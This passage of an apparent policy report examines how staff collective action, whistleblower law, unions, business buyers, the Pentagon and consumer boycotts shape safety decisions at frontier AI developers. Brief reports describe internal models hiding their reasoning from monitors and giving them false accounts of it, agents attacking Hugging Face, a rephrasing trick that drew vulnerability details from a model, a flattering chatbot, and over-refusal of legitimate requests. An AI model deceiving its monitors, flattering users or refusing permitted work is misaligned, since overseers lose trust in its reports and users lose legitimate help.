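Researchers who stay hoping for more influence later also have to consider how long they will be hard to replace. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working about six hours for every hour employees worked. Junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of hiring. For now this may make experienced people more valuable, because their attention limits how much the agents can usefully produce. But Coxon told students at Stanford that they had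 about a year to contribute at a frontier developer before AI took over the research. If that happened, losing a researcher to a more careful rival could have little effect on a developer.

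## Can employees acting together change safety decisions?

A developer that can replace one researcher with a new recruit or AI agents would still struggle if several hundred stopped work on the same day. Joint action also lets worried staff press a company to change without resigning and leaving its decisions to less careful colleagues.

### What a group can do that one person can't

A joint walkout costs a developer more than the same number of separate resignations. Suppose ten people know how to manage a developer's largest training runs. If one leaves, the other nine fill in and the disruption costs $20 million. If all ten stop work, the next model is three months late, which costs $1 billion. By threatening to stop work together, the ten might get the company to pay for a $300 million testing programme, which none of them could do alone.

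A threat to quit or strike works only if managers believe staff would carry it out. A threat to quit is easier to believe from people who have another job waiting. A threat to strike is also easier to believe, because strikers lose some wages but expect to go back to work when the dispute ends.

Speaking up is also safer in a large group, since a company can fire three critics much more easily than 300. Each person therefore has a reason to wait until others have signed. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how easily this can stop a protest. Suppose one employee out of 100 will sign a letter alone, another will sign once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on. All 100 sign. But if the second employee wants to see two signatures instead of one, the letter stops at a single name, even though opinion among the staff has hardly changed. A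 company without protests may therefore still have many unhappy employees.

Staff also know things that customers, investors and insurers don't, such as how a model behaved in pre-release tests. Managers can dismiss one person's account as a grudge, but this is harder when dozens of people from different teams describe the same problem.

### What holds staff back

Developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. A researcher with $6 million of shares due to vest over the next two years could lose them all by being the first to protest. Employees also have a financial reason to oppose a long delay, because it could reduce the value of the shares they already own.

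In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes the project as a $1.2 billion deal for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing to Israel. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but gives them much less protection when they object to what their company sells.

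In Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), current and former Google employees said that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. Many of their colleagues seem to worry more about their jobs than about military AI. The petition described in ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) had about seven times as many signers as a letter that spring against Google's deal with the Pentagon.

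Staff who worry about AI also disagree about which danger matters most. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over existing military contracts rather than fears of an AI apocalypse, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that one of her former colleagues thinks American researchers care more about the threat to humanity's survival than about military contracts.

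AI may weaken strikes too. If AI agents could keep the imaginary training run going at nearly full speed, the ten-person walkout might cost the company $200 million instead of $1 billion. That is less than the testing programme would cost, so the company would let them strike. DeepMind's union organisers told Steinhorn that they want to organise now, before companies can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable.

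### Seven campaigns

Employees have still tried several times to change what frontier developers do.

| Campaign | Demand | Support | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon | About 4,000 signers | About a dozen people resigned | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025 |
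| Altman's dismissal, OpenAI, November 2023 | Bring back Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Leave together for Microsoft | Altman returned within five days |
| Exit agreements, OpenAI, May 2024 | Stop threatening the shares of former staff who criticise the company | A few former employees | Bad publicity | OpenAI gave way within a week |
| Right to Warn, several developers, June 2024 | Let staff speak publicly about risks | 13 signers | None | California later protected some reports to officials |
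| Pentagon contracts, Google and OpenAI, early 2026 | Keep limits on military use | Hundreds of signers | None | Both companies signed contracts |
| Union at DeepMind, from May 2026 | Restore the weapons promise, create an ethics body and let staff refuse projects | 98% in a vote of union members | Refusing to work on core products | Google declined voluntary recognition; a ballot is due |
| Pacing the Frontier, several developers, July 2026 | Government help to develop tools for pacing AI | 1,134 signers at first count | None | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

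Employees won most clearly when their employer gave up little money or when its investors wanted the same thing they did. None of these campaigns forced a developer to delay a model.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

Project Maven is the usual example of successful employee pressure. In June 2018, after employees had petitioned and resigned, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

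This concession cost Google fairly little. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, although Google hoped for much more military work later. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google more than the use of AI in war.

In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to build AI for weapons, Google removed the promise from its website. A protest puts only temporary pressure on a company, while military contracts can keep getting more attractive. Unless staff can threaten to protest again, the company can wait until the pressure has passed and then break its promise.

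They did protest again in 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes their joint letter. The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was a sensible answer to Granovetter's problem, because it let people at rival companies see how many others agreed.

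Employee opposition did not stop Google or OpenAI from signing contracts with the Pentagon. Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and OpenAI accepted a similar contract. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing their company's deal, far fewer than had signed against Project Maven, although Google had roughly doubled in size since then.

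In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside. Turner lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and tried to give the company more reasons not to sign. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but Google then quietly signed the deal. Sympathetic executives were evidently not enough without many employees prepared to stop work.

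### The letter that brought Altman back

The industry's most powerful staff letter came from OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors governed OpenAI through a nonprofit, and their duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors.

By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter in which they demanded that the board reinstate Altman and then resign, and said they might otherwise join a new group he would lead at Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

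Staff also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Owning shares usually discourages employees from protesting, but here it gave nearly everyone a reason to join in. Investors also wanted Altman back, so his return can't be attributed to the letter alone.

Accounts differ on whether the staff overturned a safety decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Either way, employees removed most of the directors whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit. According to the staff letter, the board had told executives that allowing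 the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Employees with enough power to make a developer more careful can also use that power to defeat people who want more caution. They may disagree with each other or change their minds. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Sam Altman and three days later signed the letter demanding his return.

### Agreements that keep staff quiet

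Six months later, a much smaller group won a concession from OpenAI. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week, the company released most former employees from the promise.

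Changing the agreements was easy for OpenAI because it did not delay any product. Keeping them would have done the company more harm, since every potential recruit could now read about them.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories asked developers not to ban criticism about risks and to support a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might be causing the problem.

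DeepMind did not follow OpenAI's example. More than two years later, many of its London staff still had contracts that banned them from criticising it for life. Liguori made her contract public after resigning, and told Steinhorn she had found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of DeepMind employees discussed the clause, and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One said the clause was meant "to basically intimidate people", even if the company could not enforce it.

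The publicity worked. Google said it did not apply the ban to former employees and had already removed it from new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). By December it was also considering changes to the old ones. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the change.

This result is discouraging for the idea of a race to the top. Dropping a ban on criticism is one of the easiest changes a developer can make, and some DeepMind employees had asked for it by signing the 2024 letter. DeepMind dropped its ban only after one of its own researchers embarrassed it.

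### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The law now overrides some of these agreements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act. The danger must be specific and substantial, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ban also protects these employees when they report violations of SB 53. The largest developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them each month on the response.

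SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety tester would probably qualify, but someone like Coxon, who helped to train models, probably would not. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report something illegal, and a developer can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law. SB 53 also does not give anyone a new right to talk to journalists.

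Federal law also protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders if their company is listed on an American stock exchange, as Anthropic now is. That could help someone who knows their employer has lied to investors about safety.

British law is broader in some ways. It protects workers who reasonably believe they are revealing a danger to health or safety in the public interest, and it cancels any contract term that would stop them. But workers must meet stricter conditions if they go to the press rather than to their employer or a regulator. The European Union scheduled its whistleblower directive to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

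These laws help people pass on information, but they don't require a developer to do what its staff want. Employees who fear they have misjudged the rules may still say nothing.

### A union at DeepMind

A union could give employees more lasting influence than a letter, because it still exists after the publicity ends. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London began trying to form the first union at a frontier developer. They asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, on behalf of about 1,000 people.

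The campaigners want Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Their plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

The 98% vote in favour included only union members, so it does not show what most of the office thinks. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. In early December, staff were still waiting for the formal ballot, which would cover about 1,200 people. Organisers hoped more than half would vote.

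Winning the ballot may not give DeepMind's UK staff a say over military contracts. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes the company describing the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". When a union wins recognition this way, British law requires the employer to negotiate only on those subjects, unless both sides agree to add others. DeepMind now argues that staff can't use the process to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

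Strikers face a similar limit, because British law protects them only when a dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment or how the employer allocates work. A demand for the right to refuse a project probably fits that description better than a demand that Google cancel a contract. But the right to refuse would achieve less, because Google could give the project to someone else.

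DeepMind's staff have some leverage. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing people and has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori thinks AI developers could not withstand a strike, because their models need constant maintenance. One researcher told Nolan that employees had always got their way by making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. A recognised union could do this repeatedly, even if the law never required Google to discuss weapons with it.

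Unions are still rare in this kind of work. Steinhorn cites US government figures showing that 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one. Recruiting should get somewhat easier in Britain, where a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

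### Pacing the Frontier

The biggest joint letter from AI developers' staff about losing control of AI made no demands of the signers' employers. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The signers warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

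akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved that day, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Most staff did not sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that signers made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. He notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Anthropic's figure may be highest because its staff worry more about safety, or because their chief executive had shown that it was safe to sign. Even so, nearly a quarter of first-day signers stayed anonymous.

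At Anthropic and OpenAI, the letter looks much more like employees campaigning with their employers than putting pressure on them. Both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also suited their commercial interests, since a developer loses much less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone. The signers did not threaten to do anything if their employers carried on as before.

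They had good reasons to address the government, though. A letter telling Anthropic to stop would have left OpenAI free to continue, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to slow down. Employees who think the race itself is the problem may reasonably prefer to help their employer lobby for rules rather than fight the company.

The letter could also put pressure on companies later, because a developer that has endorsed the need for these tools will find it harder to oppose a specific government proposal for them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, went further than the letter in a comment beside his signature, saying that developers should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports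 the comment and adds that Meta declined to discuss the letter. Meta did not endorse the letter, so its employees who signed put at least a little pressure on their own employer.

The organisers gained signatures by keeping the request mild. Mowshowitz thinks they were right, because people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or when to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter played down the danger. He pointed out that its phrase "emerging risks" could mean models breaking out of tests or machines replacing humanity. A vague letter is also a poor basis for a strike, since the signers have not agreed on what their employers should do.

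It is hard to find a decision that the letter changed. The accord that developers signed at the White House two months later sets no limit on speed. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits. But both had signed the letter themselves, so they may have been leading their staff rather than responding to them. Coxon also signed the letter, six weeks before he resigned.

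### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on accounts of internal debates from more than two dozen people. These sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it.

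Nobody outside the companies could have learned this by using their products. But the sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how representative they were.

Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and pointed to its recent delay in pretraining.

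The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models for internal use, which would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. But Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and unreleased models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Mills reports no joint demand or threat to strike. Unless employees agree on one, executives can listen to their concerns and still make the decision themselves.

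### Staff at the least careful developers

Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the only major American developer missing from "Pacing the Frontier". Its employees may be less worried about AI than those at other developers, or they may be more afraid of losing their jobs. In 2022 SpaceX fired several employees who had helped organise an open letter criticising Musk.

There is no well-known case of employees at xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba acting together to make their company adopt a safety practice. The 62 signers from Meta are a start, but they asked the US government, rather than Meta, to act.

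Employees at more careful companies can't easily change safety decisions at less careful ones. A strike at Anthropic would slow Anthropic, and its customers could move to a developer whose staff were still working. To influence a less careful company, organisers would need enough support among the people who train its models, many of whom chose to work there knowing its reputation.

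## Do customers pay for safer AI?

Customers can put pressure on developers whose employees never protest, because every company that sells AI needs buyers. Businesses are in the best position to do it. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue. According to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), five customers provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers pay by usage and have made no commitment for future years, so a large buyer could credibly threaten to leave unless the developer adopted a particular safety practice.

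### How a large company buys a model

A hospital group that wants a model to summarise patients' records might begin with a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions. Its purchasing staff would ask how the developer encrypts data, which of its employees can see the data, and how soon it would report a break-in.

The hospital then asks for certificates so that it doesn't have to take the answers on trust. American buyers usually want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over its systems and data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Neither covers what a model can do, so a developer could earn a clean SOC 2 report while selling a model that explains how to make nerve gas.

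ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, comes closer to AI safety. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it has a system for managing AI risks, including a process for assessing how its AI could affect individuals and society. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The auditor checks that the company follows its own process but does not test the model, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

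The hospital's lawyers next want to know whether the developer will train on the records, how long it will keep them and in which country. Developers compete hard on these data terms. Anthropic, for example, lets eligible organisations manage their own encryption keys and see logs of who has accessed their data.

The lawyers also negotiate liability. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. In a hypothetical case where the hospital pays $2 million a year and a faulty model costs it $30 million, it can recover only $2 million. The hospital may bargain for a higher cap for data breaches, or require the developer to carry insurance.

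Finally, doctors try the model on old records for a few weeks and count its mistakes.

| Step | Product harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Yes, mainly theft of data | Indirectly, if good security also makes the model harder to steal |
| SOC 2 report | Yes, mainly theft of data | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, through the developer's own risk process | Partly, but the auditor does not test the model |
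| Data terms | Yes | No, and strict privacy can make misuse harder to detect |
| Liability cap | Yes, up to the cap | No |
| Trial use | Yes | No |

The hospital could learn more about catastrophic risk. Anthropic lists outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR, and developers often publish some of the results. But purchasing staff have no pass mark for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and their managers will judge them on whether the summaries are accurate and the records stay private.

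Very powerful models may be starting to change this. The technology research firm Forrester prepared guidance for clients on how to discuss two of Anthropic's models with their boards. But Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* is mostly about the buyer's own security, data and dependence on its supplier.

### What buyers say they want

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and a major investor in Anthropic, has surveyed business buyers several times. In its 2024 survey of 600 American IT decision-makers, 46% of those who had switched models gave "security and safety" as a reason, just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). That is the best result for safety in any of these surveys, but Menlo counted security and safety as one reason. A bank worried about leaking customer data therefore counts the same as one worried about biological weapons, and the first worry is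 surely more common.

Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* surveyed 150 technical leaders at companies building AI products. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo concluded that performance drove these decisions and that lower prices persuaded few buyers to settle for an older model. Menlo did not rank safety separately.

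Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm and an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. Security and cost had become more important to them, alongside accuracy and reliability. Here too, security probably meant protecting the buyer's own information.

By 2026 many buyers were worried about the cost of AI. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations had cut back on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, because heavy use was so expensive. None of these sources reports how much more buyers would pay for a model if its developer let outsiders evaluate it.

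### Why businesses chose Claude

Anthropic has an unusually strong safety reputation and has also done very well with businesses, but the reputation may not be the reason for the success. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the corporate card company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's coding ability explains more of this. Menlo surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in late 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of large companies' spending on models, but 54% of their spending on models for coding. When Andreessen Horowitz surveyed large companies again in early 2026, Anthropic was strongest in software development and data analysis, and buyers credited rapid gains in capability. Forrester attributes Claude Code's popularity to its ability to reason through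 many steps of a software project. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* adds that Anthropic also benefited from concentrating on business customers early.

Sales in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that businesses weren't buying Claude mainly because its developer was careful. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth largely to the quality of Anthropic's models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive. A competitor's better model should have mattered less if caution had been the main reason to buy Claude. Other things changed that summer too, so this is only suggestive.

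A safety reputation could still help win a cautious buyer that considers two models equally good. Warnings about danger can also be good advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a business analyst's essay, expresses sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, since a model too dangerous to release sounds very capable.

Customers pay premium prices for Claude, but Fried describes Anthropic's ability to keep charging those prices as a bet on the quality of its models.

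### Customers who wanted fewer safeguards

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it introduced a safeguard that inconvenienced business customers: to use the new models, they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Many had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep what they type or what the model answers. Anthropic said the change did not affect ordinary consumers, whose conversations it already stored.

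The rule was meant to help catch attackers who divide a break-in into dozens of requests that each look harmless. A developer that keeps no record of past requests may never notice such an attack. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic's view that these models need safeguards that work over a period of use "rather than on a single request at a time". Only approved reviewers could see flagged data, and Anthropic logged each time they did. But JetStream, which sells security services, warned that the rule was still a serious matter for customers who must protect medical records, legal advice or financial information.

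Many businesses refused to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark and did not want to expose its secret test questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero data retention.

At the start of September, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1, after businesses had objected and OpenAI had adopted zero retention for its own frontier models (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Anthropic promised a new system that would eventually let it watch for misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic also discusses the retention problem in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz cites it as one reason for the company's slower growth that summer.

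This is a very clear case of customer pressure, and it was directed against a safeguard. The customers acted reasonably, because a hospital would have borne the privacy risk while the benefit of catching hackers would have gone mostly to other people. The outcome may not be bad for safety, because the pressure led both companies to look for a less intrusive way to detect misuse. But neither has disclosed exactly what its system would count as a cyberattack, so outsiders can't tell whether it will catch as much as the old rule did.

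Customers had also complained that the new models refused too many legitimate requests. Many of these refusals came from safeguards that interrupt a conversation and pass it to a more restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic advertised its updated models in September by saying that users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and that some would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. In the same week, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it. OpenAI also limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

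Fewer interventions do not necessarily make a model more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 990 of every 1,000 interventions interrupt honest users and 10 stop someone dangerous. A better filter could make 850 fewer interventions and still stop all 10 dangerous users, while a looser one could make 850 fewer and stop only two. Anthropic's percentages are consistent with either. Customers can't tell the two filters apart from their own experience, because honest users are interrupted less often with both, and the people a dangerous user might harm won't notice a missed intervention before they are harmed.

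OpenAI's warning is evidence that a developer will sometimes annoy customers for the sake of safety. But OpenAI had strong reasons other than customer demand. Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk, and both companies were trying to reassure governments and investors before going public.

Even without complaints, a developer loses revenue by enforcing its own rules. Fried reports that Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. At the third quarter's level of sales, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop distillation, because it helps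 competitors, but less commercial reason to pursue other violations by paying customers.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's most important business partners, did complain that a safeguard was too weak. It invests in Anthropic, resells Claude and also competes with the company. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes media reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took this to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two new models, and Anthropic took both offline. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and said that competing models could produce the same information without any trick. Amazon's motives are unclear. Its complaint had so much effect because it reached the government, and few customers could get a model withdrawn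 that way.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of War has gone much further than any business in punishing a developer for restricting how its AI is used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute.

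In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept the wording. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision, and that AI made it possible to monitor citizens on a scale existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but would not let a supplier dictate what the armed forces could lawfully do.

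Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. The designation also prevents defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, whereas ordinary customers can't usually stop other companies from using a product.

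By mid-June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg. It also promised never again to depend on a single AI provider. That makes it harder for any one developer to insist on limits, because the Pentagon can give the work to another.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government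 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The ruling's reasoning is a problem for careful developers, because a company that can prevent dangerous uses of its model can also prevent uses that a customer considers essential. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Writing on 20 November, Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) expected the court to agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

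Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was about 0.4% of the nearly $50 billion in annual revenue it was on course for in June. The wider damage is harder to estimate. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned of "political backlash" against its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). But companies must list possible risks in a prospectus, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers only weeks after the designation.

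A developer with lower revenue or more government work might have given in to the Pentagon. Google and OpenAI both signed contracts on terms closer to what it wanted, despite protests from some of their staff, so the limits Anthropic defended did not spread to its main rivals.

### Consumers who left ChatGPT

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon boosted a consumer boycott called QuitGPT. The campaign had started a few weeks earlier, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated a large sum to a pro-Trump group. After the agreement, people who objected to military AI had an obvious alternative in Claude, whose developer had just refused the Pentagon.

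The app analytics company Sensor Tower measured the immediate effect in the United States. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9% over the previous month. ChatGPT downloads rose 14% on the Friday, then fell 13% on the Saturday. Claude downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

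These percentages look large because they compare one day with the next, and uninstalls are normally few. OpenAI had just announced that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. In early March, the campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. If all of them had left permanently, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.2% of its users.

Claude gained much more in proportion to its size. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that about 11 million people used the Claude app on 2 March, nearly three times as many as at the start of the year. Its estimate for ChatGPT was about 250 million. Some of Claude's growth came before the dispute. Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements in February that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so even a large rise in consumer subscriptions adds only modestly to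 its income.

OpenAI kept the contract, but the boycott may have changed it a little. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Employees and outside critics were complaining at the same time, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone.

Consumers acted quickly here because the issue was simple and widely reported, and they could switch to a free app in a minute. A boycott over a skipped evaluation or poor protection against theft would be much harder to organise.

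Consumers have also demanded the return of a riskier product. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, with GPT-5, which flattered them less. Many people had become attached to GPT-4o and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A few months earlier, users had complained that the same model flattered them too much. Consumers evidently disagree about how much safety they want, even when they are the ones at risk.

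### Governments' purchasing rules

A government could correct some of this by demanding safety evidence before it buys. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and ensure that people can intervene. High-impact systems are those that affect matters such as people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies can waive these requirements in some cases, and the rules do not cover national security systems.

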